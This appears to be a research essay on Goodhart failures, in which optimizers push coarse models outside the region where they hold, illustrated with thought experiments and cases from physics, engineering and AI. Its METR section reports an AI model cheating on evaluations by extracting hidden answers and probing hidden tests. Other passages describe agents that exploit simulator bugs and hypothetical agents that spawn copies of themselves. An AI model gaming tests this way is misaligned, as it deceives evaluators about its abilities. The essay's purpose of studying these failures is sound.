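A coarse model breaks when an optimizer moves the world outside the conditions where the model is accurate, so this failure is mainly extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms.

In *model insufficiency*, the regulator relies on a simplified rule that is roughly right in the observed region, such as a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.01M², and the regulator has seen only values of M between 0 and 5. In that range, the rule G = M is wrong by at most 0.25. But G peaks at 25 when M is 50 and then falls. When M is 100, the regulator expects G to be 100, but it is 0.

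In a *change in regime*, the rule may be exactly right in the observed region, but a different relationship holds outside it. The paper's simple model is G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a.

The cheapest plan for the four-room house involves both forms. The rule that every room is at the mean temperature becomes steadily less accurate as heat moves into room A. Its largest error is 6 degrees when A is at 26, 30 when A is at 50, and 60 when A is at 80. The water supply, by contrast, works normally until the pipes freeze. Very precise measurements in ordinary houses could reveal an error that grows with the spread between rooms, but no measurement of water flow in warm pipes would show what happens when they freeze.

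The division also depends on the level of description. Freezing is a change in regime for someone who knows only temperatures and flow rates, but the same laws govern the molecules in water and ice. A detailed enough molecular model would predict the burst pipe using the same rules throughout.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions do not fit broken abstractions perfectly. They describe extremal Goodhart in one place as selection that pushes states into a region where old relationships fail, and in another as a problem of worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value. If the mean temperature is the proxy, the house meets only the first description, because its mean is an unremarkable 20 degrees. The cost and the spread between rooms are what is extreme. The formula for a change in regime has the same limitation, since its boundary a is a value of the metric. For coarse variables, the boundary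 has to lie among the fine states:

G(s) = M(s) + x if s is in the valid region, and G(s) = M(s) + y if it is not.

Someone who monitors only M can't tell which case applies. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can predict the point where optimizing a general-purpose AI system's proxy starts to backfire. For a coarse variable, there may be no proxy value that marks this point, because good and bad realizations can share the same value.

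Broken abstractions are sometimes causal Goodhart failures instead. Manheim explains in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that a failure is causal only if an action changes the causal structure itself. A mistaken belief about causes can produce just regressional or extremal effects. In his example, a campaign to protect crops by removing the birds that eat them fails because the birds also eat other pests.

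In an ordinary house, air moving through open doors keeps the rooms at similar temperatures. A buyer who searches a million existing houses for the lowest heating bill at a mean temperature of 20 degrees may find one with a single very hot room, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. A program that shuts the doors and seals room A removes the mechanism that kept the temperatures similar, so its failure is causal Goodhart. Holding a match near the thermostat's sensor is also a causal failure, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*, because it changes the reading and leaves the rest of the house cold. Often nobody has checked whether the coarse model holds under such actions. Manheim expects causal failures to be harder to avoid through caution than regressional or extremal ones, partly because the harm may become obvious only after a long delay.

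The troll who closes roads to make a traffic map inaccurate is an adversarial case. He picks an exceptional realization because the coarse model fails there, whereas the planner in the house only wants a lower bill. But adversaries work through the same mechanisms as the other three kinds of Goodhart failure, so a single failure can be both adversarial and extremal.

### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky's hypothesis of *edge instantiation* is that, for most scoring functions people might write down or teach to an advanced AI system, the highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme.

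One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from his reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score counts faces and ignores their size, and halving a solid face's width, height and depth lets the same material make eight times as many. The system therefore shrinks the faces until any smaller ones would no longer count as smiling faces. Yudkowsky stresses that the ambiguity of "smile" is only part of the problem. Picking at random among things that look like smiles might occasionally produce something strange, but maximizing their number does so systematically.

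In another example, someone tells an AI agent to fill a cauldron with water. They want about four buckets, but the agent's score increases with the amount of water, so it ranks 4,000 buckets above four and floods the workshop.

An obvious fix is to give the agent a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that extra water doesn't raise the score. But an agent that maximizes its expected score can still raise it by making success more likely. If pouring in four buckets would work with a probability of 99.9%, the agent might reach 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

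The owner could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, an approach known as *satisficing*. This permits the modest plan but also the flood. If any step in the agent's planning favors the flood for some other reason, the agent may choose it. Yudkowsky's example is a component that proposes plans while trying to minimize its own disk usage. A satisficing agent might also build a maximizing one, since that is one way to reach the threshold.

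The planner in the four-room house was already satisficing on the mean temperature, and it used cost to choose among the ways of achieving that mean. Satisficing on a coarse variable can keep its value ordinary, but the optimizer can still choose among the detailed states that produce that value based on whatever else it maximizes or minimizes.

Yudkowsky concludes that edge instantiation is hard to patch, though he does not claim it is unsolvable. If the owner forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the agent can build other agents that move the rest, a pattern he calls the nearest unblocked strategy. His general reason to expect such failures is that many separate stages of an agent's thinking may rank options and choose those near the top. His evidence is a set of thought experiments, which show how each patch could fail but not how often a real system would find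 the loophole. The hypothesis assumes that an optimizer has no built-in concern for what people meant, and that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full.

### Extreme outcomes and broken laws

Edge instantiation and broken abstractions overlap, but each can occur without the other. In the flooded workshop, every coarse law still holds. More buckets mean more water, a full cauldron overflows, and the overflow soaks the floor. An owner with an everyday understanding of water could have predicted the flood from the plan. The mistake was in the score, which rewarded water that the owner didn't want.

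A coarse law can also fail when nothing looks extreme. In the discussion below Manheim's essay, one participant imagines asking for a glass of water from an AI system that distinguishes ordinary water from heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces the usual hydrogen. The system supplies equal amounts of each. The volume and temperature are normal, but the rule that clean water is safe to drink no longer holds. One glass would do no harm, but someone who drank nothing else would eventually be poisoned, and the participant notes that the effects might not appear for months. The example shows that a realization can be exceptional while its coarse value is ordinary, but it gives no reason to expect optimizers to choose heavy water. Heavy water is expensive, so a planner that minimized cost would avoid it.

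| Case | Is the outcome extreme? | Does a coarse law fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded workshop | Yes, in the amount of water | No |
| Glass of half-heavy water | No | Yes: clean water is safe to drink |
| Tiny smiling faces | Yes, in number and size | Yes: a smile indicates a happy person |
| House with one hot room | Not in its mean temperature, but in its cost and spread | Yes: a house with a mean of 20 degrees is comfortable |

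The two failures need different corrections. The workshop owner could improve the score without any new concepts, for example by subtracting points for water on the floor. The person who asked for a drink could not exclude heavy water with any score based only on the water's amount and temperature. They would need a finer description that distinguishes heavy water from ordinary water.

### Unmentioned features

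An observation by Stuart Russell connects the two ideas. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he writes that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only k of n variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their budget model to prove this observation as a theorem. Besides the limited budget and the lowest possible value for each feature, the theorem assumes that the cost and the proxy are continuous, that the cost strictly increases with every feature, that the proxy strictly increases with every feature it includes, and that the optimization converges to a state that maximizes the proxy. Every feature the proxy omits then ends at its lowest possible value, for the reason given earlier. Neth points out that the proof assumes nothing about true value. The theorem therefore also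 covers a proxy that people chose only because it was correlated with what they wanted.

Neth's example shows how the harm can develop. True value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units, and an optimizer raises happiness, lowering beauty only when the budget requires it.

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
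|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimizer uses the unused part of the budget, which does only good. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty. The beauty lost per unit of happiness gained starts at 1.5 units and reaches 19 by the end, so the last quarter-unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. Another optimizer might take a different route, since the theorem determines only the end point.

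Beauty is a separate feature in this example, whereas the mean temperature of a house depends on every room, so no room is left out entirely. But the temperatures of the four rooms can still vary in three independent ways without changing the mean, and this freedom plays the role of the unmentioned features. In a gas, fixing the temperature and pressure leaves more than 10²² numbers free to vary.

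The theorem applies to the house after a change of variables. Let m be the mean temperature and t the temperature of rooms B, C and D. Room A is then at 4m − 3t, and the total cost is

(4m − 3t) + 9t = 4m + 6t.

The cost increases with both m and t. A planner that maximizes the mean on a budget of 200 lowers the unmentioned feature t from 20 to 0. This raises the mean from 20 to 50 degrees, with room A at 200. The original planner also lowered t to 0, because it minimized the cost while holding m at 20, which made the cost 80 + 6t.

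Russell was right to write "often", because optimization doesn't act on every difference between realizations of the same coarse description. Swapping two air molecules in room A changes the fine state but saves nothing, so a planner has no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

The theorem also suggests how a coarse law fails. In ordinary houses, a mean temperature of 20 degrees goes with a warm bedroom, so the owner can measure the mean and expect the bedroom to be warm. The planner takes heat from the bedroom to raise the mean, or to achieve it more cheaply. Neth remarks that correlations like this disappear under optimization pressure because the optimizer minimizes unmentioned features.

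### When the minimum does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the unmentioned features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem uses a *compactness* condition. For any level of true value, the states that reach it within the budget, ignoring the lower limits on the features, must form a set that includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unaffordable or worse than that level.

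They prove that compactness holds exactly when every proxy that omits a feature can do unlimited damage. Optimizing such a proxy eventually pushes true value to or below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content and affects four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has every feature at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.07 and drives the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is 0, the total is about 14.1.

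Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds even in his two-feature example, where optimizing a world that starts at (2, 2) raises the total from 4 to 4.25. This improvement depends on beauty being unable to fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −0.3, the same optimization would lower the total to about 3.96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explicitly state that their theorem requires low minimums, so this objection applies less to the theorem than to its use as evidence that harm will occur in practice.

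Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true value function with a lower bound. For any level below that bound, every feasible state has a value above the level, and the feasible states extend forever as the features fall. Neth illustrates the problem by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states, so maximizing happiness still leads to the same bad corner, where the value is 0.986 instead of the best possible 0.9987. The proxy fails in the same way as before, but the condition that was supposed to identify such failures no longer holds.

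Neth also proposes *Minimal Balance*, which requires that every state with the highest feasible true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best state, although it may still improve on the present, as it does from (2, 2). Neth's Actual Balance, introduced earlier, instead compares the outcome with the present. It holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6, because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the total is only 4, because maximizing the proxy increases the total.

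He also defines two measures of the loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap in true value between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, about 2.4 in this example. It is the most that would be worth giving up to find and maximize true value instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the drop in true value from the starting state to the result. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) but −0.25, a slight gain, when starting from (2, 2).

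Minimal Balance requires even less knowledge of value than Actual Balance does, since it depends only on which states are best. The theorem is easy to prove from Actual Balance, because if the optimizer minimizes a feature, and minimizing that feature makes the world worse than it is now, the harm follows immediately. Showing that the condition holds in a particular case is harder, especially for features nobody has thought to list. Neth's results also concern only where the optimization ends, not how long it takes to get there, and an optimizer that stopped at the second row of the table would have done some good.

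### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can lead to an extreme even if it includes every feature that people care about. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an essay from Dovetail Research, considers proxies that increase with every such feature but may trade them off at the wrong rate. If no feature of a feasible state can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind ranks that state above all other feasible states. A restaurant manager who values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely.

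How wrong the rate must be to push the optimum into a corner depends on the shape of the budget. In Neth's example, a proxy that gives happiness three times the weight of beauty leads to about 3.91 happiness and 2.32 beauty, with a true value of 6.23, not far below the best possible 6.64. Beauty falls to 0 only if happiness has at least 19 times the weight. In the four-room house, however, each further degree costs as much as the last, so even a tiny difference in cost between one room and the others sends the planner to a corner.

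Another result in the essay resembles the problem of coarse models more closely. Suppose someone tests a proxy by sampling states and accepts it if it rarely differs from true value by more than a small amount. Unless the test requires perfect agreement, some proxy will pass it and still have its highest value at the worst possible state. The construction adds a narrow spike to the proxy at that state, much as a coarse model can be accurate almost everywhere but badly overrate one rare realization. The result concerns unlimited optimization and proves only that such a proxy exists. The researchers concede that their construction is not particularly natural, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

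## Recorded cases of optimizers and experimenters leaving a valid region

The overheated room and the tiny smiling faces are thought experiments, but coarse laws have also failed in laboratories, on circuit boards and in engineering software. The oldest case here, from magnetic resonance, involves no optimizer. It shows that it can take little effort to build a state that would almost never arise by chance.

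### An echo from a silent sample

Hydrogen nuclei behave like small magnets. In a strong magnetic field, slightly more of them point along the field than against it, which gives a sample a net magnetization. A radio pulse of the right frequency and length tips this magnetization sideways. The magnetization then rotates around the field direction and induces a voltage in a nearby coil. In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) studied such signals in liquids, including water and glycerine, whose hydrogen nuclei rotated about 30 million times a second.

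The signal soon fades, because no magnet is perfectly uniform and nuclei in different parts of the sample rotate at slightly different rates. In a water sample, Hahn measured a spread of about 0.2 gauss in a field of roughly 7,000 gauss. This is only 3 parts in 100,000, but at 30 million turns a second, some nuclei gain more than 800 turns on others every second. After a millisecond or so they point in all directions around the circle, so their contributions cancel and the coil picks up almost nothing.

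The coarse variable here is the net magnetization, and the fine state includes the direction and rotation rate of every nucleus. Under a simple coarse law, a pulse can only turn magnetization the sample already has, so a sample with none will give no signal. The law is correct when random disturbances have scrambled the nuclei. Hahn's sample also had no net magnetization, but when he applied a second pulse a time τ after the first, a signal appeared at time 2τ with no further intervention.

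The mechanism is easiest to follow if the second pulse is twice as long as the first, so that it flips every nucleus through half a turn. Take a nucleus that rotates faster than the average by δ. By time τ it is ahead by an angle of δτ. The flip turns this lead into an equal lag, and over the next interval τ the nucleus gains δτ again:

−δτ + δτ = 0.

The result does not depend on δ, so the fast and slow nuclei all realign at the same moment. In the simplest case Hahn analyzed, both pulses were the same length and the echo reached half of the original magnetization. He noted that doubling the second pulse could in principle restore all of it. When he tried this, the echo grew, but unevenness in the radio field prevented a full recovery.

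The two routes in the consistency condition therefore give different results. Summarizing first gives a magnetization of zero, and it stays zero under the coarse law. Applying the pulse, waiting and then summarizing gives half the original magnetization.

Almost none of the arrangements with no net magnetization would line up again after a pulse. Yet Hahn realigned the nuclei with a second pulse that treated them all alike, without knowing the direction of any nucleus or controlling any of them separately. This worked because the first pulse had pointed them all the same way, so each one's lead afterward depended only on its own rate of rotation. An optimizer may likewise need much less control over the fine state than the number of particles suggests, if the system's history has left a usable pattern in it.

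The pattern fades because neighboring nuclei disturb each other's rotation and molecules drift into places where the field is different. In glycerine, Hahn measured a decay time of 0.023 seconds from these disturbances. They reduce the echo to about 42% of its full size when the pulses are 10 milliseconds apart, and to less than 0.02% when the pulses are 100 milliseconds apart, where the coarse law is accurate again.

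According to Jeener (2023), Hahn explained the echo by the ordinary dynamics of non-interacting nuclei in an uneven field. That explanation implies no violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Jeener therefore objects to accounts that present the echo as a realization of the physicist Josef Loschmidt's idea of reversing the momentum of every particle in a system.

The coarse description fails because it discards the correlation between how far ahead each nucleus is and how fast it rotates, which the echo depends on. One remedy is a richer description that also tracks how the direction of each nucleus relates to its molecule's position. Under that description, the silent sample and the scrambled one have different coarse states, and the entropy does not fall during the echo. Another remedy is to attribute irreversible behavior to the sample's surroundings, which gradually destroy the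 correlations, rather than to the limits of measurement. On either view, the net magnetization alone does not determine what the sample will do next.

### A circuit that digital logic does not describe

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports an experiment that used selection to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose logic cells and connections engineers can rearrange by loading a string of bits.

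Engineers describe such chips with digital logic. In this coarse model, every signal is a 0 or a 1, each cell computes a fixed function of its inputs, and a cell can affect only the cells it is wired to. The fine state consists of the continuously varying voltages and currents in the transistors.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson limited it to a 10-by-10 block of cells in a corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. The cells therefore had to measure times about five orders of magnitude longer than their own delays, which many people thought impossible.

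Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favoring those that scored higher. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, and took two to three weeks.

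To find out how the winning circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of its cells at constant values and checked whether it performed worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to digital logic they could not have affected it. But when he fixed one of them, the circuit performed much worse. He suggests that such cells acted on their neighbors through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

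Under the coarse model, the same bits should also produce the same behavior on any equivalent set of cells. When Thompson loaded the best circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, but at 43 degrees its output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts, and at 23.5 degrees its output for the lower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

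Thompson explains that a logic gate is really a small group of high-gain transistors, and that the digital model holds only if designers avoid many ways of connecting these groups. Engineers normally follow rules that exclude those connections, but his search was not bound by them. The base distribution, in which exceptions to the digital model are rare, is therefore the set of circuits that engineers build. Exceptions may be quite common among circuits encoded by random strings of 1,800 bits, so anyone who relies on their being rare has to specify the distribution.

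Thompson did not see the result as a failure. He wanted selection to be free to use the physical behavior of silicon, and he thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more of the chip for the same task. The circuit lacked portability, which engineers take for granted in a digital design. The score measured performance in one place on one chip, so it did not account for portability. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might not succeed, since no test could cover every combination of conditions.

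*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from transistors, without the capacitors that usually set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, although an oscilloscope showed that it did not oscillate stably. It used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough over the 2-millisecond measuring period to score well. The law that a circuit's output depends only on its own components failed here.

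### Checkerboards in structural design

Engineers who want the stiffest bracket or beam for a given amount of material can use a program to search for its shape. The program divides the available space into small square elements and decides which to fill. It calculates stiffness with the finite element method, which in its simplest version computes only how far the four corners of each element move and estimates the deformation inside it by interpolation. The corner movements are the coarse variables, and the full pattern of deformation is the fine state.

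The calculation is accurate for ordinary designs whose parts are many elements thick. But optimizers that used it often produced checkerboard regions of alternating filled and empty squares. The filled squares touch each other only at their corners. A real structure like this would have almost no stiffness, because all the force would have to pass through single points, but the numerical model overestimates its stiffness.

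We can calculate the size of the error for a large checkerboard stretched evenly. The corners could relieve the strain and keep the repeating pattern only if alternate corners shifted in opposite directions. That shift would stretch one side of each square as much as it compressed the other, so it would save no energy, and the corners stay where even stretching puts them. Every square then has the same strain, and the calculated stiffness of the whole is the plain average of the two materials' stiffnesses. With half of the squares empty, this is half the stiffness of solid material in every direction.

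No real sheet that is half empty can have half the stiffness of a solid sheet in every direction. Parallel strips of solid material reach half the full stiffness along the strips but have none across them. If the sheet must be equally stiff in all directions, the theoretical maximum is a quarter of the full stiffness.

For heat flow, we can compare the same kind of calculation with an exact answer. A checkerboard of two materials with conductivities a and b conducts heat like a uniform material with conductivity √(ab). If b is a thousandth of a, the true value is about 0.032a. The four-corner calculation gives about 0.5a, nearly 16 times the true value.

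A plain average is also the theoretical maximum stiffness of any mixture, so no other arrangement of half the material can score higher than the checkerboard. A common technique for producing clear-cut designs increases the checkerboard's advantage. It allows elements of intermediate density but treats them as disproportionately weak, for example by cubing the density to calculate stiffness. A uniform region at half density then has an eighth of the full stiffness, while a checkerboard with the same amount of material appears to have half, which is four times as much.

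Randomly filling even a 10-by-10 patch would produce a checkerboard less than twice in 10³⁰ tries. The optimizer produces the pattern by adjusting elements in whatever direction raises the calculated stiffness. Dividing each square of the finished design into many smaller elements reveals the error, because the model can then represent the deformation around the corners. Giving the elements an additional rotational freedom reduces the patterns only slightly and does not change the checkerboard's calculated stiffness. A modified integration rule for more elaborate elements does lower that stiffness.

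### Simulated worlds

Errors in a learned simulator can mislead an optimizer in a similar way. A well-known early example is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The experiment used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is more than 750.

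Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. Together, these networks formed a learned version of the game. They then used an evolutionary search to train a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside this learned version.

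In the first experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. No movement does this in the real game. The learned model had reproduced the rule that monsters shoot, but only for the kinds of movement in its training data. Ha and Schmidhuber add that the controller had access to the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find manipulations that a normal player would never discover.

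To make such tricks harder, they increased the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses among possible next frames. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
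| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers that had nearly perfect scores in the learned game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. A trick that depends on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies. However, too much randomness makes the learned game so hard that the controller learns less.

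The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never shot, no matter what the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored about 2,100. The search did not need to find a rare state because the model was wrong everywhere. A comparison with random play inside the learned game would separate exploitation from this general error, but the published results do not include one. The extinguished fireballs are a better example, since those monsters did shoot at other times, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how often this happened. More recent experiments with planners, such as those in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested exploitation more directly, with mixed results.

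Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek from Baker and colleagues (2020), in which two teams of learning agents could move boxes, ramps and walls. The designers assumed that walls would keep objects in. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the room, because the program let agents apply force to themselves even when they were off the ground. The designers' coarse model of their program failed, but the agents, unlike the controller in Doom, were not misled, because they were scored only in the simulator.

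Batra and colleagues (2024), whose account Dharna and colleagues also include, searched for many different ways for a simulated humanoid robot to move forward. They classified these gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and they expected a share of zero to be impossible. Such tasks usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which had kept that assumption true. When the researchers removed this cutoff, the robot immediately fell over and used its hips to slide forward, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

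### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

Evaluators of AI systems use the coarse law that a model has the skill a task requires if it passes the task's tests. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had difficulty applying this law when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

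GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

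| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it did not use. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

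This case only loosely resembles the others. A passed test can come from skill or from a leaked answer, much as a mean temperature can come from evenly distributed heat or from one room at a lethal temperature. But nobody has specified a distribution over ways of passing, and some of the range in the table comes from disagreement over what should count as success. Even with METR's standard method, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end.

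### How well the cases fit, and how common they are

The checkerboard fits the argument best. The coarse calculation works well for ordinary designs but overestimates the checkerboard's stiffness, so the optimizer selected a structure that was less stiff than people wanted. The extinguished fireballs fit almost as well, but there is no figure for how often they occurred. Thompson's circuit fits if portability was among the expected benefits, and the hide-and-seek agents fit if their designers wanted strategies that also made sense outside the simulator. The spin echo fits only part of the argument because it involved no optimization or loss, but it provides the clearest measurement of two futures from one coarse state.

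These cases do not show how often optimizers or experimenters leave a valid region. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, 16 of them newly documented, and conclude that unexpected behavior is commonplace in modern AI. But they chose cases that were surprising and did not count the projects in which nothing surprising happened.

Collections like this can also make the problem look rarer than it is, because people can report only the failures they notice. Bird and Layzell found their radio because they used an oscilloscope to check a circuit with a nearly perfect score, and Thompson found the unconnected cells because he tested the cells of a circuit that already worked. Without those checks, both circuits would have looked like ordinary successes.

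Estimating a rate requires a fixed set of tasks with every result reported, as in the recent tests of planners. METR's tasks could provide a rate for cheating, but its post gives only a comparison with other models. Checkerboards can be predicted from their mechanism. The calculation overestimates the pattern's stiffness on every mesh of simple four-cornered elements, so any strong search for stiffness on such a mesh will tend to produce checkerboards unless the engineers prevent it.

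## Restricting the optimizer to states where the coarse model holds

If a coarse model fails only outside its valid region, one remedy is to specify that region in the model and keep the optimizer inside it. The model then predicts correctly for every plan the optimizer is allowed to choose, however hard it searches.

### Models that state their own limits

Armstrong's definition of a model includes the conditions under which the model holds. He defines a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. The features are the quantities the model describes. Q gives the probability of some features given others, and E contains the situations in which those predictions are reasonably accurate. For a gas, F is pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, Q is the ideal gas law, and E is the range of ordinary temperatures and pressures. For Newtonian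 mechanics, E excludes the speeds, energies and gravitational fields at which relativistic or quantum effects matter.

Armstrong mainly studies what happens when someone replaces one model with a wider one, but E can also serve as a limit on an optimizer. He argues that people don't need to solve a problem for situations they can avoid. A robot that sorts two kinds of object doesn't need a theory of every possible object if people remove the odd ones before it sees them.

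In causal abstraction, the set of allowed interventions similarly restricts actions. Beckers and Halpern give an example in which the fine state is an object's mass m, height h and velocity v, and the coarse variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. A 1-kilogram object at a height of 1 meter, moving at 1 meter per second, has a kinetic energy of 0.5 joules and a potential energy of 9.81 joules. Doubling only its mass doubles both energies.

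The coarse model wrongly predicts that setting an object's mass to 2 kilograms changes nothing. An object with that mass could have any pair of energies, depending on its height and velocity, so Beckers and Halpern's rule for translating interventions turns "set the mass to 2" into "do nothing". They restore consistency by allowing only interventions that set mass, height and velocity together, because each such intervention produces one definite pair of energies. This restriction refers to three fine variables that do not appear in the coarse model.

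### Why a coarse restriction admits the exceptions

Suppose a restriction instead specifies a set C of permitted coarse values. The optimizer may then choose any fine state s for which τ(s) is in C. If an exceptional realization x and a typical realization y have the same coarse value, the restriction either permits both or forbids both. To exclude x but keep y, a restriction must refer to some detail that the abstraction map τ discards.

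Armstrong's environments have this limitation because he defines them by the values of the model's own features. Someone who checks only the volume, temperature and amount of a gas before applying the gas law will not notice if all the molecules are in the left half of the container. Armstrong answers that a model needs more features if it must distinguish more situations.

Restricting the optimizer to a range of coarse values works when the model fails only at unusual values outside that range. For example, the rule relating wind speed to height fails above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a windmill builder who stays within that layer avoids the failure without knowing anything about individual air currents.

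A restriction may need only a little fine detail. For a house, adding one number, the spread between the room temperatures, would exclude the plan that heats a single room. The description would still be coarse, because each room's temperature is itself a mean, and a room with an ordinary mean could have a scorching corner. People can stop adding detail when the optimizer can't control what remains or has nothing to gain from it. If every room has a fan heater, the planner can't heat just one corner, so the four room temperatures are enough. If someone later installs separate heating panels along the walls, the same restriction may no longer be enough.

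### Three restrictions on the four-room house

Without restrictions, the cheapest way to reach a mean of 20 degrees was to put all the heat into room A, which cost 80 instead of the 200 for even heating. The table shows what happens when the owner restricts the planner. Where several plans are equally cheap, the table lists one of them.

| Restriction | Cheapest plan (A, B, C, D) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
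| Mean of exactly 20 | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 80 |
| Mean between 18 and 22 | 72, 0, 0, 0 | 72 |
| Mean of 20, no room above 30 | 30, 30, 20, 0 | 180 |
| Mean of 20, every room between 15 and 25 | 25, 25, 15, 15 | 190 |

Requiring a normal mean temperature does not stop the planner from letting rooms freeze. If it may choose any mean in the normal range, it chooses 18, which saves a little more, and three rooms still freeze.

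Capping each room at 30 degrees removes the lethal heat. Room A goes to 30, and the temperatures of the other three must add up to 50. Every way of dividing those 50 degrees costs 150, so the planner may choose a plan that leaves room D at 0. It will do so if it breaks ties by using as few radiators as possible.

Keeping every room between 15 and 25 makes the house habitable but reduces the saving from 120 to 10. Most of the larger saving was false, because it came from leaving three rooms unusable. A narrow restriction can also rule out real improvements. If the owner had required every room to be between 19 and 21, the cheapest plan would have cost 198. A rule that allowed only familiar heating methods would have excluded the heat pump.

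Restricting the optimizer, unlike correcting the objective, doesn't require the owner to know what could go wrong. The owner has to know that cold pipes burst to see why running water belongs in the score, but can write the third rule just by noticing that rooms in ordinary houses stay between 15 and 25 degrees. The rule then protects the pipes and anything else that depends on ordinary room temperatures, including things the owner has never thought about.

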